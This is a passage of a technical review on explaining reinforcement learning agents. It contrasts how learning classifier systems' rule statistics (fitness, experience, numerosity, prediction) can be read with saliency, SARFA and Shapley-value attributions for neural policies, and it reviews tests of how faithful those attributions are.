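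Wilson wanted to help the genetic algorithm find good rules, but fitness also determines how much each rule counts in a decision. Kovacs and colleagues found almost no discussion of this second effect and suspected that it was unintended. They examined it in UCS, a relative of XCS that learns from examples with known correct classes. In the original UCS, a rule's accuracy is the fraction of matching examples that it classifies correctly, and its fitness is that fraction raised to the power ν. The system then scores each class by the average fitness of the matching rules that predict it.

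The exponent ν can change which class wins. In an invented example, two rules for class 1 have accuracies of 1 and 0.5, and a single rule for class 0 has an accuracy of 0.8. If ν is 1, class 0 wins by 0.8 to 0.75. If ν is 10, class 1 wins by 0.50 to 0.11.

Kovacs and colleagues checked UCS papers by other researchers and found that all of them used ν = 10, without a theory to support that value. In their own earlier work on the 11-bit multiplexer, UCS learned nothing with ν = 5 and reached 100% training accuracy with ν ≥ 10. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* later used ν = 1 in its comparisons. A reader with the stored fitness values can reproduce a decision without knowing ν, but a rule may have a large influence on that decision because a programmer chose an exponent that worked.

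### Statistics that only record history

To reproduce a decision by a trained XCS, a reader needs each rule's condition, action, prediction and fitness. Error and numerosity affect the decision only through fitness. The calculation doesn't use experience, so a rule that XCS has updated twice can count as much as one it has updated 2,000 times.

Experience is still worth showing because it indicates whether a rule's other statistics are based on enough testing to be meaningful. Bishop and colleagues set the initial error of every rule to 0.001 and the error threshold to 0.01. A rule created by covering, which makes a new rule when too few existing ones match, therefore looks accurate before XCS has tested it. Its initial fitness was also 0.001, so it would have little influence beside established rules for the same action. But if it were the only matching rule for an action, its untested prediction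 would become that action's value.

In other systems, experience does affect the decision. The original UCS reduces a rule's fitness to 1% of its normal value until the rule has matched at least ten inputs. The fuzzy system β₄-UCS, introduced in *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution*, ignores rules whose experience is 10 or less. For each class, it then adds up the remaining rules' fitness times degree of match times numerosity. SupRB, which is designed to predict numerical values, weights its rules by both experience and error (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022, *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*). A reader therefore has to know which system a rule comes from to interpret its experience, since a value of 9 excludes the rule from the decision in β₄-UCS but does not affect the decision in XCS.

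A rule's numerosity, or number of copies, can rise when the genetic algorithm duplicates the rule or when the rule absorbs a narrower one. In an example from *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, a rule that applies whenever risk is low replaces one that applies when risk is low and the other person is a friend. A numerosity of 20 therefore does not mean that 20 separate tests have confirmed the rule, but it does give the rule 20 times the share of an equally accurate competitor with one copy.

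### High fitness does not mean high accuracy

Because fitness is a share, an inaccurate rule can have high fitness if it has no competitors. Suppose a rule has an error of 20 and an accuracy of 0.003, but no other rule for the same action ever matches when it does. Its share is 0.003/0.003 = 1, so its fitness rises toward 1. Two perfectly accurate rules that always match together, with one copy each, each end up with a fitness of about 0.5. Lanzi concludes that fitness alone is not enough to tell whether a rule is accurate, and that the prediction error is also needed.

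R1 in the left/right example has a fitness of only 0.3. It may be a bad rule, or it may be a perfectly accurate one that usually competes with two or three equally accurate rules. The agent chooses the same action either way, but a person deciding whether to trust it would want to know which explanation is correct.

Lanzi describes versions of XCS that make fitness easier to interpret by using a rule's own accuracy instead of its share. In simple one-step problems, the version that computes fitness directly from the error learned fastest and produced the most compact solutions. In harder problems, Wilson's original design learned faster than this version, though with larger populations. Lanzi judged the original design the best trade-off overall.

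SupRB scores each rule by its own error and the share of the input space it covers, so the score does not change when another rule joins the population. Heider and colleagues compared SupRB with XCSF, a version of XCS for approximating functions, on four regression datasets. XCSF had lower errors on two, though only slightly on one of them. SupRB did better on the third, and there was no significant difference on the fourth. In these tests, at least, using fitness that a person can interpret rule by rule did not reduce accuracy much.

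Other designs make the statistics harder to interpret. In the system introduced by *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators*, a rule's output is one component of a larger calculation and cannot be compared directly with the correct answer, so every active rule is updated with the error of the whole system. The accuracy formula is the same as in XCS, but a low error shows only that the rule took part in good predictions.

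### Recent rewards count most

With β = 0.1, each new payoff contributes a tenth of the updated prediction, and the weight of older payoffs shrinks with each update. If a rule has always led to a reward of 1000 and the rewards stop, its prediction falls to 900 after one update and to 349 after ten, matching neither the old reward nor the new one during that time.

This also makes predictions noisy when rewards are random. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1000 or 0 with equal probability. The prediction settles around 500 but keeps fluctuating with recent rewards, with a standard deviation of about 115. The values in the left/right example differ by only 57, so if the rules had learned from rewards as noisy as these, a few lucky results could have decided which action had the higher value, even though XCS would still be following its rules exactly.

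XCS updates only the rules for the action it takes, so a rule for an action that the agent now avoids keeps its old statistics indefinitely. The rule's experience is only a count of its updates, so it would be 500 whether the updates happened yesterday or a year ago. XCS also stores a time stamp for each rule, which it updates when the rule is a candidate for the genetic algorithm. This gives some indication of when the rule was last active.

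### Where the agent has been

Coverage can mean the fraction of the input space that a rule matches or the number of observed cases it matches. *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the first measure, which it calls generality. For the multiplexer rule 001### → 1, this is 8/64, or one eighth. For a rule with ranges, SupRB divides the width of each range by the full range of that input and multiplies the results. Both calculations give equal weight to inputs the agent sees constantly and inputs it never sees, whereas the number of observed cases depends on which inputs the agent has encountered.

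The difference matters in the grid with two rows and three columns. The rule "IF the row is the top one, THEN go down" covers three of the four cells where the agent has to act. In the top right cell it leads to the goal and a reward of 1, but in the top middle cell it leads into the hole.

An agent that has learned the good route goes down only from the top right cell, so nearly all the rule's updates come from the one cell where it works. The rule's prediction approaches 1, its error approaches 0 and its experience keeps growing. These statistics look excellent, even though following the rule in the top middle cell would end the episode in failure.

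One bad experience corrects this only briefly. Suppose the rule's prediction is 1 and its error is 0 when the agent tries going down from the top middle cell. With the learning rate of 0.1 and the error threshold of 0.01 that Bishop and colleagues used, the prediction falls to 0.9 and the error rises to 0.1, ten times the threshold. After 38 more successes in the top right cell, the error is back below 0.01 and XCS again counts the rule as fully accurate.

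Stein and colleagues found evidence that this problem can prevent XCS from learning a task. In MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb a hill, XCS failed to find a solution in 29 of 30 runs, while a neural network trained with the Deep Q-Network method failed in 3. Stein and colleagues attributed XCS's failures to rules that had become too general because the agent seldom visited the states where those rules were wrong.

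Experience replay stores past steps, here up to 50,000, and repeatedly learns from random samples of them. It improved results on one-step problems. On a version of the 6-bit multiplexer with real-valued inputs, it raised the average reward from 926 to 958 out of 1000. In tasks with many steps, however, it made overgeneral rules more of a problem. The stored steps came from the same unevenly visited states, so replay made the misleading error estimates settle sooner.

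When Stein and colleagues instead started episodes from more varied states, XCS no longer failed in any run of MountainCar or a 16-state chain task. This supports their diagnosis. It also means that interpreting a rule's accuracy requires knowing how the developers chose the starting states during training, which is not recorded in the population.

### Predictions of future reward

In a task with several steps, the payoff that XCS uses to update a rule is mostly an estimate of its own:

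P = r + γ maxₐ Q̂(s′, a)

XCS adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the action with the highest current estimate in the next state s′. The prediction therefore estimates the total discounted reward the agent would receive if it chose the highest-valued action at every later step, even if it is still exploring and often chooses other actions.

In the grid, with γ = 0.9, going right from the top middle cell is worth 0.9 only because the agent is expected to go down from the top right cell afterwards. If XCS deleted the rules for going down and the agent kept walking into the wall, going right would be worth nothing, but the old prediction would remain until XCS updated it with new estimates. A rule's prediction can become wrong because of a change to other rules that match in a different state.

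In XCSF, a rule's prediction also depends on the state. Bishop and colleagues used a version in which each rule computes its predicted reward as a linear function of the agent's coordinates, so one rule may predict a low reward far from the goal and a high one near it. A single predicted reward listed beside such a rule is correct only for the state used to compute it.

PPL-ST learns its predictions from complete episodes instead of estimates of the next state's value. It plays an episode with the whole rule set, then works backward from the end, assigning less payoff to earlier steps. With a single reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.95, the last step gets 1, the one before it 0.95 and the one before that 0.9025. These predictions come from observed payoffs, but they too depend on what the other rules did later in the episode.

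SAMUEL, the older Pittsburgh system from which Bishop and colleagues took the idea of strength, gives an episode's payoff to every rule that was active during it, regardless of the step. A rule with a high prediction in SAMUEL therefore tends to appear in successful episodes, but it may have contributed little to their success.

The assumption about later actions matters most when a person can intervene. Someone who lets the agent go right from the top middle cell and then takes over can expect a return of 0.9 only if they go down from the next cell.

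## How attribution methods explain a neural policy

Attribution methods explain a neural policy's decision by scoring how much each input feature influenced it. For image inputs, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image the agent received.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Among those that score features to explain single actions, 10 perturb the input, 7 use gradients and 13 use SHAP, a tool that approximates Shapley values. Another 15 build attention into the agent's network and display its weights, so Jacovi and Goldberg's doubts about attention apply to them.

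A network cannot run with an input feature missing, so each method compares the actual decision with the network's behavior on other inputs. The choice of those inputs can determine which features score highly. The multiplexer input 001000 is a convenient test. The correct output is 1, and an XCS with the ideal rules produces it using the rule 001### → 1, which checks only A1, A0 and D0.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

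A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes very slightly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a Q-network, a neural network that outputs an action value for every action. The score of feature i is the derivative of the chosen action's value:

scoreᵢ = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂sᵢ

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) traces the use of such maps for deep reinforcement learning to 2016. Some later work uses Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps from an internal layer of an image network, using gradients at that layer to give more weight to the maps with a larger effect on the action.

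Gradients require no assumption about missing inputs, because nothing goes missing. Their limitation is that they describe only tiny changes, and a bit cannot change by a tiny amount. Suppose a network computes the multiplexer with this polynomial:

f = (1 − A1)(1 − A0)D0 + (1 − A1)A0D1 + A1(1 − A0)D2 + A1A0D3

At 001000, the gradient is −1 for A1 and A0, 1 for D0 and 0 for the other bits, so it is nonzero for exactly the bits that the rule tests. Adding 5 × D1(1 − D1) to the polynomial doesn't change the network's answer on any of the 64 inputs, because the term is 0 whenever D1 is 0 or 1. But it raises the gradient for D1 to 5, the largest of the six. This gradient correctly describes how the network responds to values such as D1 = 0.01, which the agent never receives.

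Smooth gradients average the gradient over random points near the input, so the result depends less on any one point. Integrated gradients cover a longer distance. The user picks a baseline input b, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from b to the actual input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the network's outputs on the input and on the baseline. The baseline stands in for missing information, and a feature that has its baseline value always scores 0. With a baseline of six zeros, D0 is the only bit of 001000 that differs, so D0 scores 1 and both address bits score 0. These scores are the same for any smooth network that computes the function exactly. They correctly account for the difference between 000000 and 001000, but the address still matters, since flipping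 either address bit of 001000 changes the answer.

Chen and colleagues add that a viewer cannot tell from high scores what the agent will do. In their Pac-Man maps, food and ghosts could score highly even when the agent needed many steps to reach them. A viewer who took a bright spot for the agent's next destination would be adding that interpretation from their own knowledge of the game.

### Perturbation and SARFA

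Perturbation methods change part of the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. They need no access to the weights. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, describe two earlier versions. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small region of an Atari game image to get a perturbed state s′, and scored the region by the change in the action probabilities π or in the state's value V:

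½ |π(s) − π(s′)|² or ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

Iyer and colleagues used the drop in the value of the chosen action â, which is Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â).

The developer has to decide what a perturbed feature should look like. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, write that the developer can set a pixel to zero or another constant, blur it, or crop it. Their own method trains a network to produce the maps, and it worked best when hidden pixels were filled with the game's background. They warn that a perturbed input may not be physically meaningful, in which case the score reflects the network's behavior in a situation that cannot arise.

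They also object that perturbing one region at a time ignores joint effects. For 001000, flipping each bit separately correctly identifies the bits that matter, because the answer changes for A1, A0 and D0 and for no others. For 001111, where all four data bits are 1, flipping either address bit alone changes nothing, because the new address also selects a 1, so only D0 gets a score. Yet flipping A1 and D2 together changes the answer, although flipping either one alone does not.

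Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) because earlier methods can mark features as important even when they don't explain the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen makes almost every move much worse, so earlier methods mark that queen as important, although it has no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes another move more attractive without affecting the value of the chosen one. Puri and colleagues want both pieces to get low scores.

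SARFA first converts the action values into relative values that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

It then computes the same kind of shares among the other actions only, before and after the perturbation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far these two sets of shares differ, and is 0 when they are equal. SARFA combines the two measurements with a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low:

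K = 1 / (1 + D)

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

An invented agent shows the effect. It values left at 2, right at 1 and waiting at 0, so it goes left. Perturbing three features gives these results:

| Feature | New values (left, right, wait) | Drop in Q for left | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Z | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

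Like the white queen, X affects all actions equally, so SARFA gives it a score of 0. Perturbing either Y or Z changes the agent's action, but Z scores lower because perturbing it makes waiting more attractive. SARFA therefore measures how specifically a feature supports the chosen action. Someone who wants to know what would make the agent act differently has no reason to rank Z below Y.

Like any perturbation method, SARFA needs a replacement for each feature. In chess, removing a piece changes which moves are legal, so SARFA compares only moves that are legal in both positions. Its scores also depend on the scale of the action values, so multiplying every value by ten changes the shares and the scores but not the agent's choices. When there are only two actions, as in the multiplexer, the other action always has all of the remaining share, so K is always 1 and only Δp affects the score.

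### Shapley values

Shapley values account for joint effects by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's payoff among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law, but no party can do so alone. Each party therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in size.

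For n features, let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. It is easier to picture someone revealing the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in v when it appears, and φᵢ is its average credit over all possible orders.

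Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the total change in v. Two features that always make the same difference get the same score. A feature that never makes a difference gets 0. If a game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

These conditions do not determine v(C) itself. The usual choice is to average the network's output over possible values of the unknown features, in one of two common ways. A conditional average uses only values that occur together with the known ones. A marginal average draws the unknown values as if they were independent of the known ones, which may create combinations that never occur.

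Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are correlated, conditional averages can give the ignored input a nonzero score, because its value carries information about the other. Marginal averages always give it 0. They prefer conditional averages because marginal averages can include a policy's output in impossible states, which is hard to interpret. But conditional averages could mislead a user who wants to know which inputs the policy uses.

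### Actions, returns and predictions

In their SVERL framework, Beechey and colleagues apply the same formula to three quantities: the probability of an action, the return the agent achieves, and an estimate of that return. SVERL averages over the states the agent visits under its own policy, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it.

- For an action, v(C) is the average probability of that action over the visited states that share the known features.
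- For the return, v(C) is what the agent would earn if it acted with only the known features whenever it was in the state in question, and normally everywhere else.
- For a prediction, v(C) is the average estimate of the return over the visited states that share the known features. The agent's behavior does not change.

In their example, a self-driving car passes two junctions, each with a sign that shows a direction and a distance. The first sign says right, 10 miles. Both turns there lead to the goal by equally long routes. The second says left, 2 miles, and a wrong turn ends the trip in failure. Each action costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so the returns are 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Direction and distance each identify the junction, so they receive equal scores:

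| Junction and action | Score for the action | Score for the return | Score for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles; turns right | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles; turns left | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign influences the turn but not the return, because either turn would have been fine. At the second junction, a car that could not see the sign would turn at random, and its expected return would be 4, the average of 9 and −1. Seeing the sign raises the expected return by 5, and the two features share the credit for this increase. The prediction scores are small because they only reflect how far 8 and 9 are from their average of 8.5.

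A user who mistakes one kind of score for another can be badly misled. Beechey and colleagues' agent plays tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent and has to block a line to avoid losing. The opponent's two marks in that line get the highest scores for the return, but all the prediction scores are 0 because every game ends in a draw, so no square helps to predict the result. Likewise, a network that always solves the multiplexer predicts the full reward for every input, so all six bits have prediction scores of 0.

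### Approximating the scores

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. With 36 features there are about 69 billion sets C, and the average for each set may involve every state. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore train neural networks to estimate the values, an approach they call FastSVERL.

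One network learns to predict the probability of an action from a state with some features hidden. Many states then look the same, so its best prediction is the average probability over those states, v(C). A second network learns to output the Shapley values for any state, and a final correction makes them add up to the right total. Scores for the return require a third network, which estimates the return the agent would get if features were hidden from it in one particular state.

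Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to calculate exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all the networks they tested, though errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. On versions with 24 to 36 features, training settled after roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million updates. There are no exact values to compare with at that size, so this result shows only that the second network learned to fit the first one's estimates.

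Their work also deals with problems specific to reinforcement learning. When the only data came from earlier versions of the policy, reweighting it reduced the error, but not as much as using fresh data. They also trained the explanation alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors rose sharply when the policy changed quickly, while 10 or 50 updates kept them fairly low. They also replaced the first network with a single randomly sampled state at each training step. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact averages.

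FastSVERL makes Shapley values practical to compute for larger policies, but the explanations then depend on the accuracy of additional neural networks as well as on the choice of v(C).

### One multiplexer decision, explained both ways

The XCS explanation of this decision consists of the two rules that match 001000, one for each answer. Both rules test only A1, A0 and D0.

We calculate the Shapley values assuming that all 64 inputs are equally likely. The bits are then independent, so conditional and marginal averages are the same. Because the multiplexer is the sum of the four terms in the polynomial above, we can calculate the values for each term separately. Each unknown factor averages 1/2, so each term averages 1/8 when no bits are known.

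In the first term, (1 − A1)(1 − A0)D0, all three factors equal 1. The term rises from 1/8 to 1, and A1, A0 and D0 share the gain of 7/8 equally, so each gets 7/24, or 14/48.

In the second term, (1 − A1)A0D1, the factors are 1, 0 and 0. D1 comes first among these three bits in a third of the orders and takes the term from 1/8 to 0. In a sixth of the orders it comes second, after A1, and takes the term from 1/4 to 0. In the remaining orders A0 has already made the term 0. D1's score is therefore −(1/3)(1/8) − (1/6)(1/4) = −4/48, and A0's is the same. A1 doubles the term to 1/4 when it comes first, so its score is (1/3)(1/8) = 2/48.

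The third term mirrors the second. In the fourth, all the factors are 0, so whichever bit comes first removes the whole 1/8, and each gets −2/48. In units of 1/48, the scores are:

| Term | A1 | A0 | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − A1)(1 − A0)D0 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1 − A1)A0D1 | 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| A1(1 − A0)D2 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| A1A0D3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
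| Total | 10 | 10 | 14 | −4 | −4 | −2 |

The totals add up to 24/48, or 1/2, which is the difference between the output, 1, and the average output, 1/2. Integrated gradients give the same six numbers for the polynomial if the baseline is 1/2 for every bit.

D1, D2 and D3 all have nonzero scores, although changing any or all of them leaves this output at 1. There is a good reason for these scores. Someone who knows the function and learns the bits in random order would start with a probability of 1/2 that the output is 1. If they learn that D1 is 0 before they know the address, the probability drops to 3/8, because there is one chance in four that the address selects D1. If they already know the address, learning D1 doesn't change the probability. D1's score of −4/48 is the average change over all orders, and it correctly measures how much D1 helps to predict the output when the address may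 be unknown.

With A1, A0 and D0 as they are, D1 has no effect on this decision, so it would be wrong to conclude that D1 = 0 counted against the answer or that setting D1 to 1 would support it. The score is also not evidence of how the network works inside, because the calculation uses only the outputs on the 64 inputs. Every network that computes the function exactly gets the same scores, and so does an XCS that never uses D1 for this input.

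The first error can mislead users, as the input 001100 shows. It differs from 001000 only in D1, the output is still 1, and the same rules match. But D1's score is now +4/48 instead of −4/48, and A0's score is 0 because its contributions from the four terms (14, −14, 2 and −2) cancel. A user could conclude that A0 was irrelevant, although the matching rules test it and flipping A0 and D1 together would change the answer.

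### The dispute over relevance

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, turn mismatches of this kind into a general objection to Shapley values. They define a sufficient reason as a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason from which no value can be dropped. For 001000, the only such set is A1, A0 and D0, so the other three bits are irrelevant. For 001100, A1, D0 and D1 form a second set, because the answer is 1 whether A0 selects D0 or D1. A0 is therefore relevant despite its score of 0, while D2 is irrelevant despite its score of −4/48.

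Their own, more extreme example is a function of four bits that outputs 1 when the first bit is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. For the input 0000, the output is 0. Flipping any one of the last three bits changes the output, but the first bit is irrelevant. The first bit has a Shapley value of 0.172 and the others have −0.120 each, so the irrelevant bit has the largest score in absolute value.

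To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four bits, with 16 inputs each. The right-hand column follows from their counts:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
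| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Nonzero scores for irrelevant features are therefore common in this collection, but completely misleading rankings are rare. The collection contains every possible function, and nobody would train a policy to compute most of them, so the percentages are weak evidence about real agents. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how such functions are distributed. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs.

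A defender of Shapley values could reply that they and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) addresses this reply by proving that a feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision. Someone looking for what could have changed the decision can therefore ignore irrelevant features, and a nonzero Shapley value for such a feature would mislead them. This is a strong argument against using Shapley values for that purpose, but it does not show that they are wrong about how much information each feature carries, which is how Beechey and colleagues interpret conditional averages.

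Beechey and colleagues also doubt that irrelevant features are common, since neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. This does not answer the objection, because Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance for a single decision. The multiplexer uses D1 for a quarter of its input strings, but D1 is irrelevant to its decision on 001000.

Later work by the critics narrows the disagreement. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problems entirely to the choice of v(C) and keeps Shapley's formula. Its replacement for v(C) draws on games used to measure voting power, in which a group either wins or loses, as in the parliament example. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires that a feature score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

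One game that meets this requirement sets v(C) to 1 if the known features guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. For 001000, it gives A1, A0 and D0 a score of 1/3 each and the other bits 0, in agreement with the rule. For 001100, A1 and D0 score 5/12 each, A0 and D1 score 1/12 each, and D2 and D3 score 0. These scores are less useful for predicting the agent's output from incomplete information, because a set of features that makes the output 99% likely gets the same value as no features at all.

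## How faithful attributions have proved in tests, and how rule sets compare

Attribution scores for a neural policy are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of how the policy reaches its decisions. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe two unsatisfactory test cases. Researchers know the mechanism of a rule list or a small decision tree, but the explanation is essentially the model itself, so an attribution method has nothing to get wrong. With a deep network, the method can produce a confident but wrong explanation without anyone being able to tell.

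To avoid both problems, Maier and colleagues built a test case, a software copy of the Atari 2600 game console on which gradient methods can run. It reproduces a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tried. Engineers know how every part of the console works, so they can compare an attribution with the true mechanism. The team has shown that such comparisons are feasible but has not yet scored any attribution method this way.

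The existing evidence comes from less direct tests. Researchers change the network or its input and see whether the explanation holds up, or they ask a reader to predict the agent's behavior from the explanation.

### Tests on image classifiers

The best-known test changes the network and checks whether the attributions change too. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency methods can be insensitive to a network's parameters or to the labels it learned from, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts. If a heat map looks much the same after the weights are scrambled, it cannot explain what the network learned. It may still look convincing, for instance because it traces the outline of an animal in a photograph.

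Passing this test is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. For example, scrambling a network's weights would change its Shapley values for the multiplexer, but the original values can still be nonzero for a bit that is irrelevant to the decision.

Another common test removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how much worse the network does. A network trained only on intact images may fail because the altered image differs from those it was trained on, so Hooker and colleagues retrained the network after each removal. Several attribution methods then did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels. Later work found that replacing the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort the results.

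The order in which researchers remove features also affects the measured faithfulness. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that some methods look highly faithful when the highest-scoring features go first but poor when the lowest-scoring go first. In the studies it compares, integrated gradients often scored badly, and methods that average attribution maps over noisy copies of the image did better.

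### What people concluded from maps of Atari agents

All of these tests concerned image classifiers. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found no comparable literature for reinforcement learning agents, so they first surveyed how researchers used saliency maps there. In 90 papers they found 46 claims, from 11 of the papers, that cited a map as evidence about an agent. All 46 claims interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation for its behavior. Only three of the 46 were supported by further experimental evidence. Some of the claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

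Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, using versions of the games in which they could move objects directly. They used three kinds of map: gradients, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, and Iyer and colleagues' method of masking whole objects.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the wall, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. If that explained the brightness, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks are shifted sideways. Instead, it became fainter when the bricks were shifted left and stronger when they were shifted right. Shifting the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

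In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: resetting it to 0 at intervals, showing random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. The changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score's brightness over time was nearly the same as in the normal game. The correlations between change in reward and change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

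Nearby enemies seemed brighter, so the third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was significant.

These results count against the explanations drawn from the maps more than against the maps themselves. If a network responds to a tunnel in only one part of the screen, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves, and here that change helped refute the popular explanation. In Amidar, the maps correctly marked the score as an influence on the agent's play, but they did not show how the agent used it. A rule with a condition such as "score between 400 and 450" would show this. Atrey and colleagues conclude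 that saliency maps are a tool for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which the saliency maps of Atari agents gradually came to resemble the gaze patterns of human players, a trend that went with better play. This resemblance makes the maps more plausible, but it doesn't test their faithfulness, because an agent could play well while using quite different parts of the screen.

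### Two measures of fidelity that disagree

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods on neural policies for four games with numerical inputs, and five of those methods on two games with image inputs. The paper uses "fidelity" for measures of how the policy responds to changes in its inputs, which is a different sense from the one defined earlier.

For one pair of measures, Xiong and colleagues set the highest-ranked features to zero and recorded how often the policy still chose the same action, then did the same with the lowest-ranked features. A good ranking should give a low number in the first case and a high one in the second. For the other pair, they added a little random noise to the features instead and measured how far the policy's output moved, so the highest-ranked features should produce the larger number. They averaged each measure over different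 numbers of changed features.

Four of the methods show how much the choice of measure matters in Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole:

| Method | Same action, top features set to 0 | Same action, bottom features set to 0 | Output change, noise on top features | Output change, noise on bottom features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
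| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |

Integrated gradients do well on both measures, setting features to zero and adding noise to them, while SARFA does badly on both. TabularSHAP has the best results when features are set to zero, but noise on its "unimportant" features changes the output more than noise on its "important" ones. TabularLIME has the opposite problem. A developer could therefore make either TabularSHAP or TabularLIME look more faithful than the other by choosing the measure.

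Both measures have biases. In Cart Pole, zero means a centered cart, an upright pole or no movement, so setting a feature to zero gives the policy false information instead of removing information. Adding slight noise avoids this, but it tests only how the policy responds to states very close to the original. Xiong and colleagues also observe that a method tends to do well when it perturbs inputs much as the measure does.

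TabularSHAP, the researchers' own method, had the best result in seven of the eight comparisons that set features to zero in the four numerical games. It trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the policy, then computes SHAP scores for the trees rather than for the neural network itself. The scores can therefore identify features that matter to the policy's behavior without showing how the network uses them.

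The methods did worst on Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. For six of the seven methods, zeroing the lowest-ranked features changed more actions than zeroing the highest-ranked ones. These figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods did, because Xiong and colleagues ranked features both by score and by absolute score, and reported whichever ranking did better.

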